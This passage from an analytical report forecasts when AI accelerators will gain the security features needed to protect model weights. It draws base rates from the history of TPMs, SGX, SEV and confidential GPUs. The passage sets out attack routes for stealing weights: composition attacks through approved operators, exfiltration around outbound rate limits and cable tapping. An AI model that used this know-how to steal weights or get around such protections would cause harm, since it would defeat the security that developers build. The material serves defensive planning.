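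Arm announced memory tagging in 2018, and Google's Pixel 8 brought it to phones in October 2023 as an option that developers could switch on. Apple made its own version a standard part of the iPhone 17 in September 2025, seven years after Arm's announcement. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes changes to the company's chips, operating systems and software frameworks. Apple controlled all of these and had Arm's specification to start from, but the effort still took about five years, according to an Apple statement quoted in TidBITS's *Memory Integrity Enforcement Bolsters iPhone Security* (2025).

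Tagging was easier to adopt than MPX because the operating system can tag much of a program's memory without any change to the program. Intel is now planning tagging for its own processors and promises that software built to use it will also run on chips without it, so developers won't have to maintain two versions (Intel, 2026). The feature was introduced in 2025, and Intel still lists it as a future feature. OpenTitan has made a similar choice for its second chip, which will support CHERI, a stronger form of memory protection, but let customers with certified software leave it off (OpenTitan, 2026).

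SEV spread faster than SGX because customers could move their existing programs into it. An AI developer can adapt to new security hardware more easily than most customers, because it can rewrite and recompile its own model-serving code. But it also depends on Linux and Nvidia's closed driver, and it can't change that driver alone.

### Why IBM's sealed coprocessor does not scale to a GPU

IBM's 4758 coprocessor, which went on sale in 1997, already had the physical protection that AI accelerators lack. It received the top US government security rating the following year. The card held a few megabytes of memory and a processor that was slow even for its time. IBM wrapped these in a fine mesh of conductors and sealed them in resin. If anyone drilled or cut into the package, they would disturb the mesh, and a battery-powered circuit would erase the keys.

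The 4758's physical protection has a good record. University of Cambridge researchers extracted keys from one in 2001, but they used a flaw in its software and did not open the package. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the same top rating on sale in 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. It is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state, partly because the makers publish little about the devices' defences.

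The main obstacle for a GPU is heat, which has to pass through whatever surrounds the chip:

temperature difference = power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

If the wrapping is 3 mm of ordinary resin, with a conductivity of 0.25 watts per metre per degree, and heat leaves through a surface of 10 cm by 10 cm, each watt raises the temperature inside by 1.2°C. A card in the type of slot the 4758 used could draw at most 25 watts, so it would run about 30°C hotter than its surroundings. A GPU that dissipates a kilowatt would run 1,200°C hotter. Even with resin that conducts heat ten times as well, the GPU would run 120°C hotter, which is too much for a chip.

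A metal plate or coolant pipes could carry the heat out, but they would have to pass through the barrier that is supposed to detect intruders, as would the high-speed links to other GPUs. The designer could instead put the barrier around a whole tray or rack, which leaves more room for cooling. But then technicians couldn't replace a broken part without setting off the alarm, and a false alarm might disable dozens of expensive GPUs.

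Seals that only reveal tampering would be quicker to build, as Petrie and Aarne say, because they probably don't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. They are useful for checking whether a country has kept to a treaty. They are much less useful for protecting model weights, because the developer would discover the theft from a broken seal only after the thief had a copy.

A small design is also easier to check for errors. Formal verification uses mathematics to test whether a circuit can break a stated rule under any input. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states the circuit can be in, so the method works best on small blocks. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) puts the full Caliptra subsystem at about 1.6 million logic gates and reports that outside firms formally verify it. Nobody could check an entire GPU so thoroughly. Security hardware for accelerators should arrive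 sooner if its designers can limit the security guarantee to a small block, but that is hard to do for model weights, which occupy most of the GPU's memory and pass through its computing cores.

### What a rich buyer can speed up

No mandate clearly shortened the time it took to design a security feature in these cases. The US military's purchasing rules and the Windows 11 requirement spread TPMs that already existed. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* expected Microsoft and Google to require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every processor, network chip and memory or storage controller supplied to their data centres. That gives chip makers a strong reason to adopt the design, but chips were still expected about two years after version 1.0. Apple and Google were not short of money, but Apple took five years over memory tagging and Google took seven over OpenTitan.

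OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is the best evidence that a committed buyer can speed up design. OpenAI (2026) says that it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out with the chip company Broadcom, and that this may be the fastest development of its kind. OpenAI was customer and co-designer, so it could settle questions about its needs immediately. It expects to deploy the first chips by the end of 2026.

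These are the company's own figures, and the announcement doesn't say how much planning came before "initial design". It describes the nine months once as "from design to production" and elsewhere as the time to tape-out, which comes before the correction rounds that delayed Intel's Ice Lake. The announcement doesn't mention any security features, so it isn't evidence that a confidential mode or a tamper barrier could be designed as quickly.

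Money has a clearer effect on how fast customers replace old chips. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding a hardware change to all leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years. Older accelerators would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Their proposal would verify how the whole industry uses its chips, so it has to wait for the older ones to be replaced. A developer protecting its own model weights needs new hardware only in the machines that hold them, and can avoid much of the wait for replacement by buying those machines early.

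### AI in chip design

OpenAI also says its own models sped up "parts" of Jalapeño's design. It doesn't compare the chip with a similar one designed without the models, so outsiders can't tell how much the models helped and how much was due to Broadcom's experience or OpenAI's money.

Most participants in Siemens EDA's 2026 survey used AI beyond trials, yet fewer projects got a working chip at the first attempt than two years earlier. AI may still have helped, because chips are becoming harder to design and few teams had integrated AI broadly into their work. But if it was saving most projects from extra rounds of corrections, the survey should have shown some sign of it.

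AI might help more with formal verification. Intel says the main obstacles include the difficulty of writing accurate rules and the computing power needed for large designs. Language models could draft the rules, but engineers would have to check them, because a badly written rule can hide the flaw it was supposed to find. Intel also claims that 80% fewer security flaws escape its checks in products developed since 2019. It credits a stricter development process and doesn't mention AI.

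### Whether faster flaw finding shortens the wait

OpenTitan says that people already use AI to find and exploit software flaws, and that more than half of these flaws involve memory errors. It gives this as a reason to add CHERI, so it has a product to promote. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *macOS kernel memory corruption exploit* (2026) describes a small team that built a working attack on a Mac with Apple's memory protection in less than a week. The commenter predicts that AI systems will make such defences become ineffective sooner, but one attack on an operating system doesn't measure how quickly AI finds flaws in a chip.

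The main reason to expect a shorter wait is that chip makers can look for flaws before tape-out, when corrections are cheap, using design files that outsiders usually lack. Intel counted 55 published flaws in AMD's confidential-computing firmware from 2023 to 2025 and 31 in its own. A company that searches harder or publishes more will also have a higher count, so these totals don't prove that Intel's products are safer, as Intel claims. But the two companies found most of the flaws themselves (62 of 86), and better tools could help them find more before customers get the product.

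Some flaws in hardware that customers already own can't be fixed. The first code that an iPhone runs is in read-only memory, so Apple can't correct it after manufacture. When a researcher published a flaw in that code in 2019, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates warnings about security flaws, said that only replacing the device would guarantee immunity. In 2026, TechSpot reported another permanent flaw in chips including the A12, which Apple had been selling since 2018. With better tools, somebody might have found that flaw years earlier, when far more people depended on the chip.

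Using AI to find flaws faster can make a chip dependable sooner but expose early customers to more public breaks. Suppose a new chip has six hidden flaws, and researchers find one a year, each shortly before a firmware fix is ready. The last fix arrives after six years, and the chip is considered dependable after two more years without a new break, or eight years in total. If AI makes the search four times as fast, the last fix arrives after 18 months and the chip is dependable after three and a half years, but early customers face six public breaks in those 18 months instead of one. If the last flaw needs new silicon that takes three years, the chip becomes dependable after 11 years without AI and six and a half with it.

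Faster discovery saves four and a half years in both versions, but only if the flaws eventually run out. New chips can introduce new flaws, as Intel's did with ÆPIC Leak, and AI doesn't yet speed up the arrival of replacement chips. A state can also use the same tools and keep the flaws it finds secret. The saving is therefore most likely for a small root of trust that its makers can search thoroughly before tape-out, and least likely for a large processor that changes with every generation.

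## Calculating base rates from a few cases

The four technologies took a median of about two and a half years to get from proposal to general availability, and the slowest took more than six. Simple arithmetic can turn these figures into odds for the next piece of hardware, but four cases give only rough odds, and they depend heavily on the starting date chosen.

### The lead times side by side

All figures in the table are in years. "More than" marks a censored case, counted up to October 2026. SEV-SNP and TDX built on earlier designs by the same companies, so they are listed last and don't count towards the first set of medians.

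| Technology | Proposal to first silicon | Proposal to general availability | General availability to first core break | Core break to repaired silicon | Proposal to dependable use, vendor's threat model | Proposal to dependable use, state with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM (sealing) | 1.8 | 6.4 | 10.8 | firmware was enough | 8.4 | more than 26 |
| SGX | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 5.0, later lost | more than 13.3 |
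| SEV, first version | about 1 | 1.7 | 0.2 | about 2.7 | never | more than 10.2 |
| Confidential GPU, one GPU | 0.6 | 2.1 | more than 2.5 | no break yet | 4.1 | more than 4.6 |
| SEV-SNP | about 1 | about 2.5 | about 1.3 | microcode was enough | about 4.5 | more than 6.7 |
| TDX | 2.3 | about 4 | about 1.4 | software was enough | about 6 at the earliest | more than 6 |

Some entries depend on which attacks are counted. The TPM's first core break is ROCA, although it affected only Infineon's chips. The GPU's figures for core breaks and for dependable use under the vendor's threat model leave out attacks on the memory bus.

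The four main cases took a median of 2.5 years to go from proposal to general availability, with a range of 1.7 to 6.4. The wait from general availability to the first core break ranges from 0.2 years to at least 10.8. Its median isn't known yet, because nobody has published a core break of the GPU itself. The median will be between 2.3 and 6.5 years, depending on when, or whether, someone does.

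Only SGX and SEV needed new silicon after their first core break. It arrived in 0.2 years for SGX and 2.7 years for SEV, so the midpoint of about a year and a half is not close to either. Intel and AMD also had time to work on the problem before the attacks became public.

### The record of reference class forecasting

Project planners call this approach reference class forecasting. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes it in three steps. The planner picks a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that people who plan a project step by step tend to be too optimistic. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, later applied it to transport projects, and the British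 government made it mandatory for estimating the cost of new ones.

The method has a fairly good record, though not in every setting. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on it. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 public building projects in Turkey, especially before the design was finished. After that, methods that used project details did better. A study of transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt it, and a study of one very large Danish project found that it didn't improve the estimates.

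*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with two standard techniques on a construction project. The method outperformed them only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. But a planner who requires close similarity soon runs out of cases. Cantarelli and colleagues describe this trade-off as one of the method's main problems, and it is worst for rare types of project. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, for example, so one group of researchers proposed using other projects of similar novelty and complexity as the reference class. The shortage of cases is only slightly less severe for security hardware.

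Flyvbjerg's version of the method measures how far past projects overran their first estimates and adds a similar margin to the new estimate. That isn't possible here because chip makers rarely publish their original schedules, and the record gives only the total time from research to dependable use.

### What four cases can bear

Suppose the next technology comes from the same pool as the first four. Put its unknown wait together with the four known ones, and any of the five is equally likely to be the longest. The chance that the new one is the longest is therefore one in five. For n earlier cases:

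P(longer than the longest so far) = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

P(between the shortest and the longest) = (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

With four cases, the new technology has a 60% chance of reaching general availability between 1.7 and 6.4 years after its proposal, a 20% chance of taking longer and a 20% chance of taking less time. A planner would need 19 cases to be 95% sure that the next wait won't exceed the longest on record.

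This rule works whether the waits are all about the same or mostly short with a few very long ones. But it doesn't show how far beyond 6.4 years a slow case might run. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) argues for reference class forecasting but notes that the method may fail to predict outcomes with no historical precedent.

The rule also gives only a range of probabilities for waits that fall between known cases. Loots and Coolen (2026) explain in *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* that it assigns a probability of 1 ÷ (n + 1) to each gap between neighbouring cases, without specifying how that probability is spread within the gap. Four years, for instance, falls in the gap between SGX at 3.0 years and the TPM at 6.4. The gap's 20% could lie entirely above four years or entirely below. Waits beyond 6.4 years have another 20%, so the chance of waiting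 more than four years is between 20% and 40%.

All of this assumes that the cases are exchangeable, which means that knowing which case came first or last tells you nothing about which took longest. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of forecasting methods built on the same rule, derives it from this assumption alone. Hong Kong's planners made a similar assumption when they took a new project to perform no better or worse than past ones. For security hardware, there are several reasons to doubt it:

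- The cases are connected. Nvidia's confidential GPUs had to wait for AMD's and Intel's software, so a delay at one company can lengthen two entries.
- They share flaws, so one discovery, such as TEE.fail, can end several quiet periods at once.
- All four reached the market.
- The waits may be getting shorter. The TPM is both the oldest case and the slowest. With four cases, though, the oldest would also be the slowest one time in four by luck.

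Because the four cases are connected, they carry less information than four independent ones would, and the real uncertainty is wider than the formulas give. Leaving out dropped designs makes the forecast too short. A trend towards faster delivery would make it too long, but the evidence for one is weak because TDX, proposed in 2020, took longer than SGX.

### Cases that have not finished

The medians for general availability use only finished cases, which biases them toward shorter times. In a record compiled in October 2026, a project proposed in 2023 has a finishing date only if it took less than four years. Slower projects are still running, so the medians leave out some of the longest waits.

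Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It counts each case for as long as researchers know that it was still waiting, and then lets it drop out. Each time a case finishes, the estimate changes like this:

new share still waiting = old share × (1 − cases finishing now ÷ cases still waiting just before)

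TDISP, the protocol for giving a GPU direct access to a virtual machine's private memory, is a suitable unfinished case. The calculation below adds it to the four main cases, with a wait of just over three years so far, counted from 2023.

| Years after proposal | Event | Cases waiting just before | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | SEV becomes available | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
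| 2.1 | Confidential GPU becomes available | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 3.0 | SGX becomes available | 3 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |
| just over 3 | TDISP drops out, unfinished | 2 | 40% |
| 6.4 | TPM sealing becomes available | 1 | 0% |

The median is the time at which the share of cases still waiting first falls to half or less. Including TDISP raises the median from 2.5 to 3.0 years and the share still waiting after three years from 25% to 40%.

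Vera Rubin's rack-scale protection is also unfinished. Adding it wouldn't change the Kaplan–Meier estimate, because Nvidia announced it nine months ago and every finished case took longer than that. But it would make the odds less certain. Loots and Coolen also give the widest bounds, which allow for every possible finishing date of an unfinished case. With the four finished cases, the chance of waiting more than four years was between 20% and 40%. Adding TDISP widens this range to 17% to 50%, and adding Vera Rubin as well widens it to 14% to 57%.

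The Kaplan–Meier estimate is valid only if the cases that drop out are as likely to finish later as those that remain. This is reasonable for TDISP and Vera Rubin, which drop out only because the record ends in October 2026, but not for cancelled projects. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who withdraw from a clinical trial because the drug is toxic or their condition is getting worse. Companies are similarly more likely to cancel a project that is going badly. Treating Palladium, most of which Microsoft abandoned, as merely unfinished would assume that it had the same prospects as SGX or SEV. Other cancelled designs may never have become public, and no formula can account for them.

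Clark and colleagues also warn that the end of such a curve is often too uncertain to interpret. Here, the curve after the third year depends entirely on the TPM.

### A milestone that no case has reached

None of the technologies has reached dependable use against a state with physical access to the hardware. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that has not yet reached it therefore stays at 100%, and there is no median time to report.

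The four main cases still give a minimum time to dependable use. They have taken more than 4.6, 10.2, 13.3 and 26 years so far, and these figures can only rise. Their median must therefore be at least 11.7 years, halfway between 10.2 and 13.3. Three of the four have taken more than ten years, so by the rank rule a similar fifth case has at least a 60% chance of taking that long. The cases give no upper limit, because some of these products may never become dependable.

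But these companies weren't trying to stop a state with physical access to the machine. The 11.7 years measures how long the goal has gone unmet while nobody was committed to reaching it. A company that designed for that goal from the start could be faster, and IBM's sealed coprocessor suggests the goal may be achievable for a small device. We can't tell from past lead times how much faster a GPU maker would be.

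### Updating after part of the wait

A planner often starts counting in the middle, for example two years after a vendor announced a feature that customers still can't use. The quickest outcomes are then no longer possible, and the odds have to change. Doctors make the same correction for patients who have already survived for some time. *Conditional recurrence-free survival after curative esophagectomy*, a study of cancer patients after surgery, divides one Kaplan–Meier share by another:

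P(T > t + x | T > t) = S(t + x) ÷ S(t)

T is the total wait, t is the time already spent, x is the further time, and S is the share still waiting.

By the estimate above, a feature announced today has a 40% chance of taking more than three years. If it is still not dependable after two years, the chance that it takes more than three further years is S(5) ÷ S(2), or 40% ÷ 80% = 50%. The chance is higher because the feature has already taken longer than SEV did.

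The same formula gives a wrong answer later in the wait. After three and a half years, it puts the chance of waiting three more at S(6.5) ÷ S(3.5), which is zero only because the longest case on record finished at 6.4 years.

To get around this, a planner can assume that features become available at a constant rate. Four of the five features became available over a combined total of about 16 years of waiting, a rate of about 0.25 per year. At that rate, the chance of waiting more than three further years is e^(−0.25 × 3), or about 47%, however long the planner has already waited. A constant rate fits the early period badly, since none of the features became available in the first year and a half, but for a feature that is two years old the two methods give nearly the same answer.

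The rank rule's 20% and 60% can't reliably be updated in the same way. Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* that such forecasts don't in general behave like ordinary probabilities when updated step by step. They recommend updating with a full probability model and using rank-based methods to check the final forecast. With so few cases, the choice of model will affect the answer about as much as the data do.

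### Several parts needed at once

Protecting weights takes more than one new feature. Thiergart and colleagues list five for AI accelerators:

- a built-in root of trust
- memory isolation that the accelerator controls itself
- encrypted links between accelerators
- tamper protection for the computing cores and memory
- checks that only authorised code runs

Suppose each feature has a 60% chance of being available by a given year. This happens to be the Kaplan–Meier figure for three years after a proposal, although some of these features are further along than others. If the five are independent, the chance of having all of them by then is

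0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.078

or about 8%. If they always arrive together, for example because they are all on the same chip, the chance is 60%. The truth is probably in between. If four came on one chip and tamper protection came separately, the chance would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

Dependence between the features also makes it more likely that none will be ready. The chance of that is only about 1% if the features are independent, but 40% if all five depend on one chip. If the features compete for the same engineers, progress on one may delay another, and the chance of having all five on time could fall below the 8% calculated for independent features.

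A project that depends on five teams may still be very likely to be late even if each team says it will probably make the date. For a 60% chance that five independent features are all on time, each would need a chance of about 90%.

### How far the answer moves

Some choices about which cases and dates to use change the estimated wait for general availability much more than others. Six comparison cases have usable dates. SEV-SNP took about 2.5 years and TDX about 4. Apple's Secure Enclave took about one year from its patents, and Intel's MPX took about two years to reach the market. OpenTitan took just over six years, and memory tagging took seven years from Arm's announcement to the iPhone 17.

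| Choice | Finished cases | Median wait, in years | Range, in years | Chance that the next case exceeds the longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four main cases | 4 | 2.5 | 1.7 to 6.4 | 20% |
| TPM counted to key storage instead of sealing | 4 | about 2 | 1.7 to 3.0 | 20% |
| SEV counted to the availability of SNP | 4 | about 4.5 | 2.1 to 6.4 | 20% |
| Six comparison cases added | 10 | about 2.8 | about 1 to 7 | 9% |
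| Four main cases, from academic research | 4 | 14 to 15 | 5.5 to about 18 | 20% |

Adding the comparison cases hardly changes the median. The Kaplan–Meier median is still 3.0 years if TDISP and Caliptra, which has no confirmed date for general availability, also count as unfinished cases. The chance of waiting more than six years also changes little, from 20–40% with four cases to 27–36% with ten. However, the 9% estimate for exceeding the longest case is overconfident because Intel and AMD made five of the ten products.

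The median depends more on what counts as a finished product. If SEV counts as finished only when customers could get SNP, the repaired version, the median becomes about four and a half years. That figure is better for a developer that can't use a first version with known vulnerabilities.

Counting from academic research has by far the largest effect. Graviton appeared 5.5 years before the confidential GPU became available. Counting from Yee's 1994 thesis gives about 13 years for the TPM, and counting from the 2000 XOM design gives about 16 years for SGX. SEV has no obvious academic starting point, but counting from XOM gives about 18 years.

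These dates are rough, and 14 to 15 years is the typical wait only for ideas that succeeded, because many published ideas never become products. A planner who used the two-and-a-half-year median for a part that exists only in research papers would leave out more than a decade of the wait.

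## Estimating the wait for the parts that weight protection lacks

In their draft SL5 standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues list five security features that AI accelerators need and identify gaps in the chips on sale. Customers can already buy accelerators with a root of trust and with encrypted links to other accelerators in the same server. The base rates suggest that accelerators that protect their own memory without help from the main processor will become available between 2028 and 2034. Tamper protection for a whole accelerator will probably not be available before 2033.

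### What each feature has to do

The root of trust gives each accelerator its own identity and lets it sign attestation reports, as Nvidia's H100 already does. SL5 also requires accelerators that work together to check each other's identity without relying on the host. On Blackwell, customers still have to trust a program on the host to set up the connections between GPUs.

With memory isolation controlled by the accelerator, the chip controls which parts of its memory the host can read, and even an administrator with full control of the host can't override it. Blackwell doesn't meet this requirement because it depends on a TEE in the main processor.

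Encrypted links protect data as it moves between accelerators that share a model. Blackwell has them for up to eight GPUs, and Nvidia has announced them for the 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack.

Tamper protection has to cover the computing cores and memory, where the weights are readable while the model runs. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a chip could erase its secrets when it detects an intruder. They also want chip makers to prevent tampering during design and manufacture, since an attacker who alters the chip then can add a way to bypass every other protection. The closest existing products are sealed coprocessors like IBM's, which do far less computing than a GPU.

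The remaining feature is proof that only authorised code runs. Nvidia's GPUs already check the signature on their firmware, but SL5 extends this check to the small programs, called operators, that carry out each step of a model's calculation. Signatures alone aren't enough, because a hostile host can misuse approved operators. For example, every accelerator needs a command for copying data, which the host could use to copy some of the weights into the space reserved for the model's answer. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

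A developer could deal with composition attacks without the chip maker's help by merging many operators into a few large programs, called fused kernels, and verifying that no combination of them leaks data. This gives the host fewer pieces to rearrange but makes the developer's software more complicated. It is still unclear whether this approach would work for training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals.

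### A prototype that does not trust the host

The best evidence that an accelerator can do without a trusted host comes from Huawei's research centre in Zurich. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, describe a prototype on the Ascend 910A, an AI accelerator that Huawei makes for data centres. It works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and the operators with a key that it shares only with the accelerator. It also creates an authentication code for the order in which the operators must run.
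2. The host copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted data into the accelerator's memory, and puts the tasks in a queue. The user's computer signs a list of the addresses where the host has placed the operators.
3. When the host gives the command to run the model, the accelerator's firmware cuts off the host's access to that memory and to the queue.
4. The firmware checks that the queued tasks point to the right operators in the right order. If anything differs, it stops.
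5. Only then does the accelerator decrypt the weights and data and run the model.
6. The accelerator encrypts the answer before it lets the host read that part of memory again.

The order of these steps prevents the copying trick because the host must commit to its list of tasks while the weights are still encrypted.

Protection slowed the larger models very little. An 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.028% of its speed with an input of about 2,000 tokens. A 125-million-parameter model lost 16% with an input of 50 tokens, because it had so little calculating to do that encryption took a noticeable share of the time. Loading the smaller model took 50% to 71% longer, but loading happens only once per session.

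Dhar and colleagues tested only models that fit on one accelerator with 32 GB of memory, which is too little for a 70-billion-parameter model, so they did not test encrypted links between accelerators. They left side channels out of scope and gave only an informal argument for the design's security. They claim that the design resists a cloud provider with physical access, because all data entering or leaving the accelerator is encrypted. This encryption protects data on the wires outside the accelerator, but the weights are readable in the accelerator's memory, so the claim doesn't extend to someone who opens the package.

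The prototype needed no new hardware, which is the most important result for lead times. The Ascend chip already had a protected key store and a unit that controls which memory the host can reach. An earlier design for Graphcore's AI chips also removed the need to trust the host, but Dhar and colleagues say it required extensive hardware changes.

Nvidia's GPUs have a root of trust and a memory firewall too, but Nvidia's driver runs on the main processor and holds the session keys there. Nvidia would have to move the sensitive parts of the driver's work into the GPU's firmware, which may require changes to the chip.

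### One estimate worked out in full

This estimate is for memory isolation controlled by the accelerator, in a chip from a company that supplies leading Western developers. It assumes that no such company had announced a suitable design by October 2026. Ascend-CC counts as earlier research because it is a prototype, not a planned product.

1. Ascend-CC appeared in July 2024. The closest precedent is Graviton, the research design for a GPU with a TEE, which came out 3.4 years before Nvidia announced the H100. The same gap would put the announcement of a product in December 2027.
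2. With TDISP included as an unfinished case, the median wait from proposal to general availability is 3.0 years. Customers could then use the feature in December 2030.
3. For the early end of the range, suppose a company announces a design at the end of 2026 and matches the fastest of the four main cases, at 1.7 years. General availability would come in autumn 2028.
4. For the late end, suppose the announcement comes in December 2027 and the product takes as long as the slowest case, at 6.4 years. General availability would come in spring 2034.
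5. The two years needed for dependable use give a range from autumn 2030 to spring 2036, with December 2032 as the central estimate.

The first step is the weakest because it is based on a single precedent. About six years passed between Yee's thesis on secure coprocessors and the first TPM draft. A gap that long would move the central estimate for general availability to mid-2033. Even if the announcement date were known, the rank rule would still give a 20% chance that the product takes longer than 6.4 years.

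A serious break would lengthen the wait for dependable use. If the first version of SEV had not been seriously broken, it would have become dependable in April 2020. Customers had to wait until SNP became dependable in 2024, so the break added about four years.

Typical processor design times provide a rough check on the estimated range. If a developer asks for the feature at the end of 2026 and it needs a ground-up design, it would reach a chip between late 2031 and late 2034 on AMD's schedule. The earlier dates in the estimated range are therefore realistic only if firmware can provide most of the feature or a chip maker has already started.

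### Estimates for all the parts

The other estimates start from each part's latest milestone. In this table, "dependable" means dependable under the vendor's threat model, except for tamper protection, which is useful only if it withstands physical attack.

| Part | State in October 2026 | General availability | Dependable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | On sale in the H100 and Blackwell | April 2024 | April 2026, with attacks on the memory bus excluded |
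| Encrypted links in one server | On sale in Blackwell | May 2026 at the latest | May 2028 |
| Encrypted links across a rack | Announced January 2026 | Late 2027 to mid-2032, centred on early 2029 | Late 2029 to mid-2034 |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | Research prototype | Autumn 2028 to spring 2034, centred on late 2030 | Autumn 2030 to spring 2036 |
| Proof that only authorised code runs | Signed firmware on sale, operator checks in a research prototype | Same as memory isolation | Same as memory isolation |
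| Tamper protection of cores and memory | Only in much smaller devices | 2033 to 2036 | 2035 to 2038 at the earliest |

Nvidia's record suggests that rack-scale links will arrive in the earlier part of their range. It took 2.1 years from announcing the H100 to general availability, and at most 2.2 years from announcing Blackwell to supporting its encrypted links. A similar wait for Vera Rubin would end in spring 2028.

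The estimated wait for operator checking has the same range as for memory isolation because Ascend-CC contains both, and a chip maker would probably release them together. Fused kernels could come sooner, but on Blackwell the main processor's TEE would still have to make sure that the GPU ran only those kernels.

The base rates are least useful for tamper protection, since no comparable product has been released. The estimate for it is based on design time instead. It starts from a request at the end of 2026, then adds five to eight years for the protection to reach a chip and a year and a half for customers to get supported software, as with the H100. A sealed enclosure around a whole tray of existing GPUs might be faster, if engineers can remove the heat. Government research could also help. Nevo notes that the US government has kept some anti-tamper technology to itself, and proposes funding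 its transfer to commercial chip design.

A developer that needs several parts has to wait for the slowest. Leaving out tamper protection, suppose it needs rack-scale links, memory isolation and operator checks by the end of 2029. Rack-scale links will then be almost four years past their announcement, which gives them a 60% chance of being available. If a chip maker announces the other two together at the end of 2027, they will be two years past theirs and have a 20% chance. If the links are independent of the other two:

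0.6 × 0.2 = 12%

If a chip maker announces its design a year earlier, at the end of 2026, the 20% chance rises to 60% and the combined chance to 36%. Judging by these rough figures, persuading a chip maker to commit a year sooner could make a large difference. If tamper protection is also required, the chance of having everything by the end of 2029 is close to zero.

### The published timelines and what they count as done

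RAND's 2024 study suggests that the necessary measures "could take five years to implement", according to SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an article based partly on an interview with two of the study's authors. The study's conclusion and its chapter on the security levels say only that some of the efforts needed for SL5 "may require years to implement", without giving a number.

Five years from the study would be 2029. SecurityWeek gives two examples of what has to be in place by then: hardware that decrypts weights for calculation and never lets the readable version out, and completely isolated networks for training and research. The article's forecast covers organisations deploying these measures, but not a further period in which outsiders try to break them. The first example is close to accelerator-controlled isolation, for which the central estimate is late 2030, so the two forecasts are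 only a year or two apart.

Nevo's 2025 proposal for a national sprint of two to three years would finish earlier, in 2027 or 2028, but would require much less of the hardware. The sprint would bring new hardware security technology to at least Technology Readiness Level 5 out of 9. At level 5, engineers have tested the main components together in realistic conditions, but customers can't yet buy the result. If a company announced a product based on that technology in 2028, the median wait of three years would put general availability in 2031.

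The sprint would also include small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. Nevo gives no completion date for these data centres.

The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and counts the work as done when developers could switch to SL5 within six months. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the Task Force's senior director, describes a slightly different aim of increasing the probability that leading developers "are protected against nation state attacks by 2028", which goes further than being able to switch. According to MATS, a research training programme, the team is already building mock SL5 data centres with AI developers.

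The Task Force's date depends on the hardware, and Thiergart and colleagues include among their open questions whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for deployment. By the base rates, the full set of hardware will arrive at least three or four years late. An isolated site with Blackwell GPUs could meet the date, but it would lack several of the features in the draft.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Task Force's parent organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, says that without a special effort, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems can automate AI research. But the draft standard treats a developer approaching that point as a main user of SL5.

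### Whether guards and isolated networks can replace the missing chips

Many security engineers would object that SL5 doesn't have to wait for perfect chips. A chip that leaks its weights to the host is much less dangerous if the host has no outside connection, and an unprotected cable is hard to tap inside a guarded building. Intelligence agencies protect secrets on ordinary computers this way.

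The draft standard already includes most of the measures this would take. Its SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. It contains smaller isolated networks, each in a single building, for machines that handle weights. The draft calls these Weight Enclaves, but they are unrelated to SGX enclaves. Only software that the developer has tested and signed may run there.

Hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave also limits how fast data can leave. This works because weights are far larger than the answers a model gives:

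time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted outbound rate

A trillion-parameter model that takes up 1 TB is 8 trillion bits. Over a connection limited to 100,000 bits per second, copying it would take 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years, even if the thief used the whole connection and nobody noticed. The same connection could carry about 2,000 words of plain text per second, which is plenty for a team of researchers. At a million bits per second, the copy would take only three months.

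The developer would have to choose the limit carefully. A thief could store each parameter in half the space, with some loss of quality, and cut the two and a half years to 15 months. A state that plans over years might accept that wait, so the developer would also need monitoring. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits, which some considered extremely useful and easy to work with and others thought would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate work. The arithmetic supports the first group's view for a model used internally, but a service with millions of customers, or thousands of AI agents that produce text all day, would need a much higher limit.

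The draft's building requirements follow the American rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. They call for entrances with two interlocking doors and shielded racks that reduce escaping radio signals to one ten-billionth of their power. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

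How well these measures replace the missing features depends on who is attacking:

| Missing feature | What can stand in for it | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation | Isolated network and outbound limit | Read the weights from a compromised host and carry them out on a device |
| Encrypted links across racks | Guarded building and shielded racks | Tap a cable from inside |
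| Operator checks | Signed software and outbound limit | Leak weights slowly through the model's answers |
| Tamper protection | Two-person rule, escorts and inspections | Work with a second insider, or alter parts before delivery |

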